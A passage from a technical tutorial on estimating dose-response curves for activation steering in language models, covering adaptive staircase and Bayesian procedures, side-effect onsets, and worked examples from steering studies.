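| 11–12 | 0.06 | yes, yes | down 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.05 | no | up 0.01 (reversal) |
| 14–15 | 0.06 | yes, no | up 0.01 |
| 16–17 | 0.07 | yes, yes | down 0.01 (reversal) |
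| 18–19 | 0.06 | yes, yes | down 0.01 |
| 20–21 | 0.05 | yes, no | up 0.01 (reversal) |
| 22–23 | 0.06 | yes, yes | down 0.01 (reversal) |

The usual estimate is the average dose at the reversals, excluding the early ones, which depend on the starting dose. The last four reversals came at 0.05, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.06, so the estimate is 0.0575. That is close to the true value after only 23 outputs, but four reversals are too few to rely on. Levitt listed small-sample reliability among the advantages of up-down methods. But Lilljebjörn and colleagues cite a 1998 analysis in which Miguel García-Pérez found that the starting level strongly biases staircases with fewer than 20 reversals. At the pace of this run, 20 reversals would take almost 80 outputs.

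### Where staircases go wrong

A staircase gives a poor estimate of the slope. Of the 23 outputs above, 17 were at doses from 0.05 to 0.07 and none were at zero, so the run contains almost no information about the baseline. The rule for choosing doses can also make the curve look steeper than it is, because it can leave chance errors near the target uncorrected. If a dose just above the target happens to give too many positives, the staircase moves down and may leave that inflated rate in the data. It may likewise leave a rate that is too low just below the target, since too many negatives there move it up.

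Fitting a curve to all the labels is still better than averaging the reversals, because it uses every trial and can estimate other points on the curve. Lilljebjörn and colleagues fitted a curve, so they could report a 75% threshold from a staircase aimed at 67%. They had only 20 trials per condition, which they call too few in hindsight. One driver's estimated thresholds in the three conditions were 3.9%, 7.4% and 24%. At least one driver's threshold also seemed to be below the 4% minimum difference they had set between stimuli, so that driver's staircase could not settle around the target.

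Lapses cause the most trouble early in a run, when the steps are large. In the weighted staircase for 75%, one garbled output or missed label raises the dose by three units, and it takes three positives to undo this. A low ceiling is worse, because if the behaviour never appears in more than 75% of outputs, a staircase aimed at 79.4% has no dose to settle at and keeps climbing. A staircase aimed at 70.7% has a dose to settle at, but the chance of two positives in a row is at most 0.75², or 56%, so it comes back down slowly after overshooting.

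If the baseline is above the target, the staircase lowers the dose to zero and then into negative values. This happens, for example, when an unsteered model already refuses 78% of requests and the staircase is aimed at 70.7%. In a two-option task, guessing gives 50%, so a one-up one-down staircase settles at chance. Lilljebjörn and colleagues point out this weakness in an earlier study of acceleration in a real car.

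Staircases can fail with steering in a way that is rare in human detection tasks. Past the peak of a rise-and-fall curve, more steering produces fewer positives, but the staircase raises the dose after each negative. In the invented rise-and-fall curve given earlier, the rate is 88% at strength 4, 50% at strength 5 and 12% at strength 6. The two-in-a-row rule still tends to lower the dose at strength 4, but it raises the dose 75% of the time at strength 5 and about 99% of the time at strength 6. A run that reaches strength 6 is therefore unlikely to recover.

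The simplest protection is to cap the dose below the level where the decline began in the pilot run. Starting below the threshold also helps, although experiments with people usually start with an easy, strong stimulus. If the judge labels garbled text separately, the experimenter can lower the dose after a garbled output and raise it only after a coherent output without the behaviour.

### Bayesian procedures

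A staircase chooses the next dose from the last few labels. A Bayesian procedure uses all of them:

1. List the candidate curves, such as every combination of 30 thresholds and 20 slopes, and give each a prior probability.
2. Choose a dose.
3. Generate an output at that dose and have the judge label it.
4. Multiply each curve's probability by the probability that this curve gave to the observed label, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
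5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the interval for the threshold is narrow enough.

Suppose the threshold can only be 0.03, 0.05 or 0.07, each with a prior probability of one third, and the other parameters are the same as in the staircase example. An output at dose 0.05 then shows the behaviour. The probability of this result is 84% if the threshold is 0.03, 50% if it is 0.05 and 16% if it is 0.07, so the updated probabilities of the three thresholds are 56%, 33% and 10%.

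The main procedures differ in how they choose the dose in step 2. *NEST* (Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun, 2024) outlines how each developed from the last. The first, QUEST (Watson and Pelli, 1983), runs the next trial at the most probable threshold, which is now 0.03 in the example. QUEST estimates only the threshold and treats the slope and plateaus as known.

Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler's psi method of 1999 estimates both threshold and slope. It chooses the dose that is expected to leave the least uncertainty, measured by entropy:

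H = −Σ P log₂ P

The sum runs over the candidate curves, and H is zero when one curve has all the probability. For each possible dose, the procedure calculates the entropy that the probabilities would have after a positive and after a negative. It then averages the two entropies, weighting each by the probability of its label, and chooses the dose with the lowest average. With the three equally likely thresholds above, an output at dose 0.05 reduces the entropy by an average of 0.25 bits. An output at 0.10 reduces it by an average of only 0.004 bits, because each of the three curves puts the probability of a positive there above 90%.

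QUEST+, which Watson published in 2017, extends the method to any number of parameters and to trials with more than two possible outcomes. It therefore suits a judge that labels each output as showing the behaviour, not showing it, or garbled. The experimenter could then fit the onset of the behaviour and the breakdown into garbled text together.

Psi-marginal deals with parameters that affect the results but don't interest the experimenter. Before calculating the entropy, it adds up the probabilities of all the curves that share the same values of the parameters of interest. It then uses trials to estimate the lapse rate, for example, only if doing so helps to locate the threshold.

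| Procedure | How it picks the next dose | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST | the most probable threshold | threshold |
| Psi | least expected uncertainty | threshold and slope |
| QUEST+ | least expected uncertainty | any set of parameters, all together |
| Psi-marginal | least expected uncertainty about the chosen parameters | whichever parameters the experimenter chooses |

For steering, psi-marginal with a free lapse rate is usually the best of these for estimating a threshold and slope, since fixing the lapse rate biases both. But all four procedures depend on the candidate curves. If every candidate curve only rises with dose, the procedure treats a series of negative labels past the peak as evidence for a higher threshold or lapse rate, and may then test even higher doses. All four procedures also treat the labels as independent, so each trial should use a new prompt where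 possible.

The prior can come from the vector itself. *Look Before You Steer* studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many separate features, and found that the features' geometry partly predicts how much steering each one needs. One geometric measure is how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours, and its rank correlation with the required dose reached −0.546. That is strong enough to help choose a starting dose but too weak to justify a narrow prior.

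### Learned procedures

Four parameters with 30 values each give 810,000 candidate curves, and the procedure has to consider all of them for every possible next dose. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a small transformer to choose each stimulus and estimate the parameters. The transformer trains on simulated experiments with known parameters. At each step, it is rewarded when the new result makes it assign a higher probability to the true values. After training, one pass through the network gives both the next stimulus and the current estimates.

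Huang and colleagues tested the network on simulated observers with unknown threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. When the goal was to estimate the threshold and slope, the network was about as accurate as QUEST+ and psi-marginal. When the goal was to estimate the guess and lapse rates, the network and psi-marginal were clearly better than QUEST+, which used too many trials on the threshold and slope because they are easier to learn about. The network chose stimuli near the threshold when estimating the threshold and slope, and very weak or very strong stimuli when estimating the guess and lapse rates. It ran about ten times as fast as the other two procedures.

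That speed matters when a person is waiting for the next stimulus, but the gain is small with a steered model, which often takes longer to write a paragraph than any of these procedures take to choose a dose. The network also needs retraining if the experimenter wants a different prior, and its performance can drop on data unlike its simulations, such as a curve that rises and then falls, because its training curves only rise. Its prior does allow lapse rates from 0 to 0.5, the range suggested earlier for steered models.

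NEST, by Bruin and colleagues, replaces the formula for the curve with a neural network that it retrains after every trial. It prioritizes stimuli where the estimated curve is steep, where the network is uncertain, where few trials have been run and where a new label would change the estimate most. Because it doesn't assume a rising curve, it could in principle map a response that rises and then falls with dose, or one that depends on both layer and dose. In tests on simulated functions and human vision, it matched or beat the best earlier methods that also avoid a fixed formula. If dose is the only variable, generating a batch of outputs at ten doses would be a simpler way to detect a fall in the response.

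### Probabilistic bisection and resistance to steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues used an adaptive procedure to set a separate strength for each steering vector. They were testing whether a model can detect that steering has pushed it off topic and recover. They asked five Llama and Gemma models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature. In one case, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it answered a question about probability. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly on-topic explanation.

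A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The range of strengths that allows recovery differs between features, so for each feature the researchers looked for the strength at which first attempts scored 30 on average.

Probabilistic bisection starts with a prior for the threshold and tests the median. The result indicates whether the threshold is higher or lower than the tested dose, and is correct with probability q. The method multiplies the probability density on the indicated side by 2q and the density on the other side by 2(1 − q), then tests the new median. Because it keeps both sides, one misleading result doesn't permanently exclude the threshold, as it would in ordinary bisection, which tests the middle of the possible range and discards the half that the result rules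 out.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, so the density is 0.1 throughout. The first test is at 5, and an answer that is 70% reliable points higher. The density above 5 becomes 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14, and the density below 5 becomes 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The lower half now holds 30% of the probability. The new median needs another 20%, so it is

5 + 0.20 / 0.14 ≈ 6.43

If the answer at 6.43 is "lower", the same calculation moves the median back to 5.41. A wrong answer delays the search, but later answers can correct it.

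Because the scores here form two clusters, finding the strength with an average score of 30 requires each answer to come from the average of a batch of responses. In the earlier example with scores of 90 and 5, an average of 30 means that about 71% of responses derail. If each answer came from whether a single response scored above or below 30, the search would settle where only 50% derail, because the two answers are equally common there. Answers are also close to coin flips near the threshold, so a calculation based on 70% reliability everywhere will give a final interval that is too narrow.

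McKenzie and colleagues' calibration worked reasonably well, since Llama-3.3-70B's first attempts in the main experiment scored 26.3 on average. At the separately calibrated steering strengths, 7.4% of the model's 4,877 responses contained a second attempt.

The researchers also ran a sweep that tested every feature at the same ten strengths, from three standard deviations below the threshold to three above. The standard deviation here measures how much thresholds vary between features. The 2.7% peak in second attempts mentioned earlier comes from this sweep, at about 0.3 standard deviations below the threshold. The share of second attempts that improved on the first attempt was highest, at 83%, one standard deviation below the threshold.

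McKenzie and colleagues attribute the gap between 2.7% and 7.4% to differences between features. A uniform strength turns some features' outputs into gibberish and hardly affects others, so few responses fall in the range where recovery is possible. This explanation is consistent with the effect of pooling curves, since averaging over vectors with different thresholds flattens a peak, just as averaging over prompts flattens a slope. Sampling error alone is unlikely to account for the gap, because the 95% interval around the 2.7% is roughly 1% to 6%, and choosing the highest of ten levels would tend to inflate that 2.7%. A direct test would run the same features and prompts at both uniform and calibrated strengths.

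Calibration also makes the comparison between models fairer, because the steering for all five targeted the same first-attempt score. Llama-3.3-70B started again and improved in 3.8% of its responses, compared with less than 1% for each of the smaller models. Without steering, the models made no second attempts in 7,892 responses. The comparison still favours the larger model in one respect, because the researchers moved its steering to an earlier layer after finding that this produced clearer recoveries. The judge also counts only explicit restarts, not cases where a model drifts back to the topic without comment.

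Much of the recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the beginning of an off-topic answer, it started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the beginning, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched steered run. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. The model can therefore detect the problem without detecting steering, and continued steering hinders correction.

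The model's improvement after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored how well the steered model stayed on topic in three situations. It averaged 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as its own correction, and 54.5 in its own corrected text. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the particular wording of the correction or from an internal process that opposes the steering.

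There is some evidence about what that process might involve. Zeroing 26 features associated with self-correction cut the share of responses with a second attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce it. Telling the model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting raised the share to 31.7%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction produced more restarts but no higher success rate. The researchers remeasured the thresholds after each round of training, because a change in how easily the model could be steered might otherwise have looked like a change in its ability to recover.

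Because of these restarts, the definition of the outcome in a dose-response measurement has to specify which part of the response counts. If the model begins off topic and then corrects itself, the response is a positive if the judge labels the first attempt, but may be a negative if the judge labels the final answer. At a restart rate of 7.4%, this choice hardly moves the curve, but at 31.7% it could shift the threshold noticeably.

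### When adaptation pays

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that generating 100 responses of up to 256 tokens from a Gemma model took about 4 minutes on one graphics processor, and judging them took another 30 seconds. At that rate, the earlier grid of six doses with 50 outputs each would take about 13.5 minutes. In a staircase, each output has to wait for the previous label. If generating and judging one output takes 15 seconds (an invented figure), a staircase of 80 outputs would take 20 minutes. The staircase uses about a quarter as many outputs as the grid, but it takes longer and gives only one point on the curve.

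With many vectors, staircases can be faster than grids. A hundred grids would take 22.5 hours on the same machine. A hundred staircases can advance together, with one output per vector in each batch, so 80 steps of 4.5 minutes take 6 hours. This requires software that can apply a different vector and dose to each output in a batch. Choosing doses adaptively also helps when each output takes a lot of computation or labor, such as a long agent task or a response that a person has to label.

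When a steered model is tested on a fixed grid of doses, the trials at extreme doses are usually useful because the fit needs them to estimate plateaus that aren't already known. According to a laboratory handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, trials with clearly audible or clearly inaudible tones do little to improve a threshold estimate, but this applies when the plateaus are known.

Adaptation can also work in batches. One version of the staircase runs three outputs at once at the same dose, lowers the dose if all three are positive, and raises it otherwise. It balances where p³ = 0.5, or p ≈ 79.4%, the same point as the rule that requires three positives in a row, but it needs fewer sequential rounds. For a full curve, a pilot run followed by a main grid adapts in two batches, which gives much of the benefit while keeping most of the work parallel.

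If a prompt has a fixed output at each dose, as under greedy decoding, the experimenter can use bisection to find the dose where the label switches. Seven outputs narrow a range of 0 to 0.10 down to less than 0.001. This assumes that the judge is reliable and the label switches only once. The experimenter can check whether it switches back by generating a few extra outputs at doses on either side of the switch.

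### Searching for the best setting

Robertson and colleagues searched for the setting that works best, which is a different task from estimating a curve. They steered three models towards 20 concepts, such as humour, hedging and the Golden Gate Bridge, and looked for the layer and coefficient with the highest score. The score averaged two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for coherence, over 100 questions.

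Combining nine coefficients with each of 63 layers in Gemma 3 27B gives 567 possible settings. The researchers tested 50 per search, using an optimiser called a tree-structured Parzen estimator. The optimiser divides the settings tried so far into better and worse groups, then proposes new ones that are more typical of the better group. Within about 15 trials on average, it found better settings than a grid that tested every fifth layer at coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. This result favours adaptive search, but the grid was coarse, and the result doesn't show how a finer grid would compare with the same number of trials.

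They then reduced the number of layers to search. For each layer, they took the activation differences between contrasting prompts at the last token and measured how similar these differences were to each other. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest similarity reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, while the final score changed by only 0.16 points on average. The restriction clearly lowered the score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

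The saving is smaller in practice. "Best" means the best score found in the same search, so an experimenter can't tell during the search whether it has reached 95% of that score and can stop. A restricted search that misses the best layer can also look fast, because it only has to reach 95% of its own lower maximum.

The search returns one recommended setting and its score. It doesn't estimate a threshold, slope or side-effect onset, because its 50 trials are spread over many layers and few layers are tested at enough coefficients to show a curve. Averaging the concept and coherence ratings into one score also hides the dose-response relation. An unsteered model with a concept rating of 0 and a coherence rating of 100 scores 50, and so does a strongly steered model with the two ratings reversed.

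Changing the judge affects a threshold estimate more than a search for the best setting. When Robertson and colleagues had three judges rate the same outputs, the average concept scores were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1, but the judges largely agreed on which settings had stronger effects. All three chose the same best setting for 9 of the 20 concepts, and two of the three agreed for another 7. A search depends mainly on this ranking. But if the threshold is the dose where the average score reaches 50, it would change with the judge, and the strictest judge's average might not reach 50 at any dose.

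An experimenter who needs both can use the search to choose the layer, then measure the curve with a fixed grid at that layer. The grid needs new prompts so that the selection doesn't inflate the result. At the speeds above, a search of 50 trials with 100 responses each takes almost four hours, while the grid takes less than 15 minutes.

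## Finding where side effects begin

The methods so far estimate the dose at which a behaviour appears. A vector is useful only if the rest of the output is still good at that dose, so the experimenter also has to estimate the side-effect onset. This onset depends on how much damage counts as tolerable.

### Why damage has no natural threshold

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, so a rise of 0.01 in cross-entropy raises perplexity by about 1%.

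Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove how steering changes cross-entropy in their simplified model, where steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and rescales the results. In a single context, the rise is

ΔCE = ln E[e^(αM)] − α E[M]

E stands for an average over tokens, weighted by their unsteered probabilities. These equal the true frequencies, because the model has learned them perfectly. For small α, the first term is about α E[M] + ½ Var(M) α². The parts proportional to α cancel, which leaves

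ΔCE ≈ ½ Var(M) α²

For a whole training set, Var(M) is the average variance over contexts, weighted by how common each context is. The cancellation happens because training has already minimized the model's cross-entropy, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum.

In the earlier invented example with "glad" and "ecstatic", Var(M) is 0.146.

| Steering strength | Probability of the joy words | Rise by the square law | Exact rise |
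|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.0029 | 0.0032 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.073 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The square law is accurate only near zero. By strength 1 it is more than a third too low. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same limit when they measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In all their models, cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around zero and flattened at large strengths, where the output no longer depends on the prompt.

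Some of this rise comes from the intended change in the model's writing rather than from damage. If steering triples the share of joyful words, the model predicts ordinary text less well even if every sentence it writes is fluent. The theorem applies only to a measure on which the unsteered model is at its best. Accuracy on a test need not be flat at zero dose, and a weak dose could raise it.

A parabola has no kink where harm starts, and neither does the smoothly declining utility curve of Xu and colleagues. If the damage is cd², where d is the normalised dose and c is a constant, it reaches a tolerance τ at

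d = √(τ / c)

Doubling the tolerance therefore multiplies the onset by √2, or about 1.41. If c were 2, for example, the onset would be 0.07 for a cross-entropy tolerance of 0.01, 0.10 for 0.02 and 0.14 for 0.04. Two researchers with identical data could report onsets that differ by a factor of two because one tolerates four times as much damage as the other.

The tolerance matters much less when damage rises steeply with dose. Suppose the share of garbled outputs follows a logistic curve with its midpoint at a dose of 0.15 and s = 100. The share reaches 5% at a dose of 0.121 and 10% at 0.128, so doubling the tolerance raises the onset dose by only 6%.

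The experimenter should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, based on what the steered model is for. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the model clearly degenerates and ignoring everything above it. Within the remaining range, the experimenter then chooses the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping cross-entropy within a fixed limit.

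### The benchmark dose in toxicology

Toxicologists have to choose a reference dose for chemicals that do more harm as the dose rises. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, compares two ways to choose this dose.

The older method looks for the "no-observed-adverse-effect level", the highest tested dose without statistically significant harm. This level depends on which doses the study used, and a small or noisy study tends to give a higher one because it misses harm at lower doses. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an animal develops a tumour, the estimated effect at this supposedly harmless level averages close to 10%.

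The benchmark dose avoids these problems. The toxicologist first chooses a benchmark response, a change from the untreated group that is small but large enough to matter. They then fit a curve to all the data and read off the dose that produces this change. To set a safety limit, they usually start from the lower end of the dose's 90% interval, so a poor study gives a lower limit. They can also average over 16 fitted curves, as More and colleagues recommend, so that the interval reflects uncertainty about the curve's shape.

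The method transfers directly to steering, with the tolerance as the benchmark response and the side-effect onset as the benchmark dose:

1. Choose a measure and a tolerance.
2. Test the same questions or prompts at zero dose and at several others, up to a dose that does obvious damage.
3. Fit one or more curves that can only get worse as the dose rises.
4. Find the dose at which the fitted curve has fallen from its value at zero by exactly the tolerance.
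5. Bootstrap over the questions or prompts, as for the threshold, and take the middle 90% of the onsets as the interval.

The estimate is the best guess at where side effects begin, and the lower end of the interval is the safer limit for using the vector. The third step assumes that harm never decreases as the dose increases. More and colleagues state the same condition for their method, and some measures of text quality violate it.

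### What to measure

Perplexity takes little compute to measure, but it can fall as the output gets worse. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models of up to 3 billion parameters towards emotions. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3 1B, perplexity fell from 60.5 at a strength of 0.005 to 19.6 at 0.05, although the output had become much worse. The model was repeating words, as in "contentment contentment", and repetition is easy to predict. A rule that sets the onset at the first large rise in perplexity would have missed this collapse.

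A count of repeated word pairs catches this failure but misses text that is varied but meaningless. A judge or a human reader can catch both. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated text steered towards different emotions. After excluding variance due to the other factors, steering strength accounted for about 49% of the variance in comprehensibility ratings. The effect of strength also differed between emotions, so an onset measured for joy may not hold for anger.

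Fluent text can still fail to answer the question, so some studies score relevance separately. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average relevance of 44.0 out of 100 for steered answers, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two ways of prompting the model. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Steering did a lot of harm, but these averages cover all the trials, so we can't use them to find the dose at which either score began to fall.

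Task accuracy shows whether the model can still do tasks unrelated to the steering. Common tests are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Solving a word problem takes several correct steps in a row, so a small disturbance at each step could lower accuracy on GSM8K before it affects the single-letter answers on MMLU.

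Steering can also change behaviours other than the one it targets, and the effect isn't always mutual. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) found that steering a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards toxic language also made its summaries more negative in sentiment, but steering for sentiment had no significant effect on toxicity.

Each of these measures has its own curve and tolerance, and therefore its own onset. The working range ends at the lowest onset among the measures that matter for the intended use. The experimenter should choose those measures in advance, because testing twenty and reporting the lowest onset would make almost any vector look harmful.

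### How sample size creates false onsets

Many experimenters take the first dose with a statistically significant loss as the onset. That is the toxicologists' older method, and its result depends on the number of questions. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions if the answers are unpaired. For a fall from 60% to 58%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4836 / 0.0004, or about 9,500 questions per condition.

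The table shows what happens with fewer, using an invented model that starts at 60% accuracy and loses 200d² percentage points at a normalised dose of d.

| Questions per dose | Fall detected 80% of the time | Dose that causes this fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | 0.31 |
| 500 | 8.7 points | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 4.3 points | 0.15 |
| 9,500 | 2.0 points | 0.10 |

Every row uses the same model and vector, but the apparent onset is three times as high with 100 questions as with 9,500, so small studies make steering look safer.

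Random variation can also make the estimated onset too low. If steering does no harm at any of ten doses, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is up to about 40%. Fitting one curve to all the doses makes this less likely, because a single unlucky score has limited influence on the curve.

Asking the same questions with and without steering reduces the noise, because the difference in accuracy then depends only on questions whose answers change between right and wrong. Suppose 5% of questions go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right. Accuracy still falls by two points, but detecting the fall takes only about 1,600 questions, a sixth of the unpaired number. If 10% go one way and 8% the other, detecting the same fall takes about 3,500. Pairing therefore helps most at low doses, where steering changes few answers, and the onset is usually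 near these doses. Recording the probability of the correct answer, instead of only whether the model chose it, can reduce the noise further.

Even with pairing, the absence of a significant loss doesn't show that a dose is safe. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 58% on 500 unpaired questions. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 4, so the loss isn't significant, but the data are compatible with one that most users would find unacceptable. If the tolerance is 5 points, the experimenter can call the dose acceptable only when the whole interval lies above −5, and harmful only when it all lies below −5. Here the interval includes −5, so the experiment needs more questions to tell which is true.

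### Keeping incoherent outputs in the denominator

Dropping garbled outputs, as Pinto did, can make a harmful dose look like the best one. The table gives an invented example with 100 outputs at each dose.

| Normalised dose | Coherent, with the behaviour | Coherent, without it | Garbled | Rate among coherent outputs | Rate among all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 50 | 5 | 47% | 45% |
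| 0.10 | 72 | 8 | 20 | 90% | 72% |
| 0.15 | 19 | 1 | 80 | 95% | 19% |

The best dose appears to be 0.15 when the rate is calculated only among coherent outputs, but at that dose a user would get a usable output with the behaviour only 19% of the time. The coherent outputs may also be a biased sample, because they could come mostly from prompts on which the vector has little effect. The sample also changes from dose to dose.

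In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) added vectors for 821 concepts, such as "bread", to two very large models and asked each model whether it detected an injected thought. A judge sorted the responses, and the detection rates leave out those that were garbled, off topic or hallucinated. The researchers included strengths at which as few as 5% of responses were coherent at some layers. Five percent of 821 responses is about 41. If 40% of those claimed detection (an invented rate), that would be 16 responses, or 2% of the total.

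Leaving out garbled responses makes sense for Lederman and Mahowald's question, because a garbled response is no evidence of whether the model detected the injection. But the resulting curves don't show the chance of getting a detection report at each strength. To get that, the reader has to multiply each detection rate by the share of coherent responses, which they report separately.

The difference is very large in the collapsed case that Pinto excluded. The near-maximum response at dose 30 came from only the 23% of outputs that were coherent. At dose 43, only 1% were coherent.

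The simplest remedy is to report all three counts at every dose, so that readers can calculate either rate. For a claim about what a steered model will do in use, the denominator should include garbled outputs as failures.

### Combining the curves into a working range

The working range starts at the behaviour's threshold and ends at the side-effect onset. One common summary is the ratio of the two midpoints, which is the steering strength that causes harm in half of outputs divided by the strength that produces the behaviour in half. Pharmacologists call the equivalent ratio for drugs the therapeutic index. The ratio is easy to estimate because midpoints are the most stable part of a fitted curve, but it doesn't account for the curves' slopes.

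A stricter comparison uses the dose at which the behaviour appears in 95% of outputs and the dose at which 5% of outputs are garbled. The vector has a working range by this standard only if the first dose is lower than the second. For a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1, the 95% point is m + 2.94/s and the 5% point is m − 2.94/s.

The two summaries can disagree, as with these invented vectors:

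| | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour curve | m = 0.05, s = 100 | m = 0.05, s = 150 |
| Garbling curve | m = 0.15, s = 30 | m = 0.10, s = 150 |
| Ratio of midpoints | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Dose for 95% success | 0.079 | 0.070 |
| Dose for 5% garbled | 0.052 | 0.080 |
| Strict working range | none | 0.070 to 0.080 |

Vector B can steer reliably with less garbling than vector A, although A looks safer by the ratio of midpoints. A's garbling curve is shallow, so its first failures appear at low doses. At the dose where A succeeds 95% of the time, it garbles about 11% of outputs. At a dose of 0.075, B succeeds about 98% of the time and garbles about 2%.

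The strict comparison is better for deciding whether to use a vector, but it needs more data because it relies on the ends of the curves, where the choice of function has more influence. It also fails if the behaviour's ceiling is below 95%, and the experimenter must then choose a lower success rate. Pinto used a comparison closer to the first kind, checking whether the behaviour's midpoint was below the dose at which coherence had half collapsed. The midpoint was below that dose in 9 of the 10 combinations of case and setting that passed the screening. Passing this check makes it less likely that a measured midpoint merely reflects broken text, but a dose just below the limit could still garble nearly half of the outputs.

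Two separate curves also don't show how often the behaviour and coherence occur together. If 80% of outputs show the behaviour and 80% are coherent, the share with both properties can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The experimenter can measure this share directly by labelling each output for both.

To account for uncertainty, the experimenter can resample the prompts, refit both curves to each resample, and record the onset minus the threshold each time. The vector has a demonstrated working range if nearly all of these differences are positive. This works better than comparing separate intervals for the onset and the threshold because an unusual set of prompts can shift both curves together.

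### Measured cases

bamdad also measured coherence and task accuracy while steering for formality. Beyond Qwen2.5-7B's best dose, formality declined as the text broke down. In Llama-3.1-8B it never turned down, and the best dose of 0.197 was simply the last one at which the text was coherent. The table shows the share of correct answers on MMLU and GSM8K, from runs with three random seeds.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Dose 0.044 | Dose 0.284 |
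|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.58 | roughly unchanged | 0.36 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.56 | roughly unchanged | 0.37 |

MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 0.25. A score of zero suggests that Qwen had stopped giving readable answers, which is a different failure from losing factual knowledge. Mistral lost only about five points on each test at the higher dose, but its vector was the broken one described earlier.

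The lower dose may already be past one of Qwen's onsets. At that dose, its GSM8K score fell by seven points, which would exceed a tolerance of five, while its MMLU score rose. The post gives no confidence intervals for these scores. If each test had 200 questions (an invented number), the unpaired 95% interval for the GSM8K change would run from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3. Two steered doses are too few to fit a curve and estimate the onset, although Llama's accuracy must have begun to fall substantially somewhere between them.

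In another experiment, researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer by adding a single sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 15. A judge rated the answers from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. The model began mentioning the tower at a normalised dose of about 0.5, and its ratings for following the instruction and fluency dropped sharply over the same narrow range. At higher doses it wrote strings of the letter E and stopped mentioning the tower. At the best compromise, tested on 400 prompts, the average ratings were 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model told to mention the tower scored 1.55 for fluency.

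This dose is more than twice the highest coherent dose that bamdad found in a Llama model of the same size and generation, so a dose that is safe for one vector may not be safe for another. The text-generation settings also matter, since a lower sampling temperature and a small penalty on repeated words improved fluency without reducing mentions of the tower.

The working range also depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model answered well as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 but produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

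The summarisation study by Braun and colleagues is much larger, covering 13 models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, with 11 strengths from −5 to 5 and usually 250 articles for each setting. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the overlap between the steered summaries and reference summaries stayed stable up to a strength of 1.5 when steering for sentiment, but dropped substantially above 1 when steering for toxicity. Toxic language appeared only at strengths of 2 and above, where the side effects had already begun, so the toxicity vector had no working range.

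Steering strengths above 2 substantially damaged summaries from all the models, although the damage was smaller in larger models. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then began to repeat words associated with the steering. The invented facts are hard to detect because the text is still fluent, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scores can't fully capture subtle ones. Damage may therefore begin at a lower strength than the scores suggest. They also tested no strengths between 2 and 5, so the later part of the decline is unmeasured.

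Adding a prompt that asked for the behaviour lowered the steering strength needed. Gemma 12B reached a sentiment score of about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5 with such a prompt, but needed a strength of about 1.5 without one. The prompt also increased the damage at a given strength, so it lowered both ends of the working range. Overall, Braun and colleagues found that combining prompting with steering gave the best balance between control and quality.

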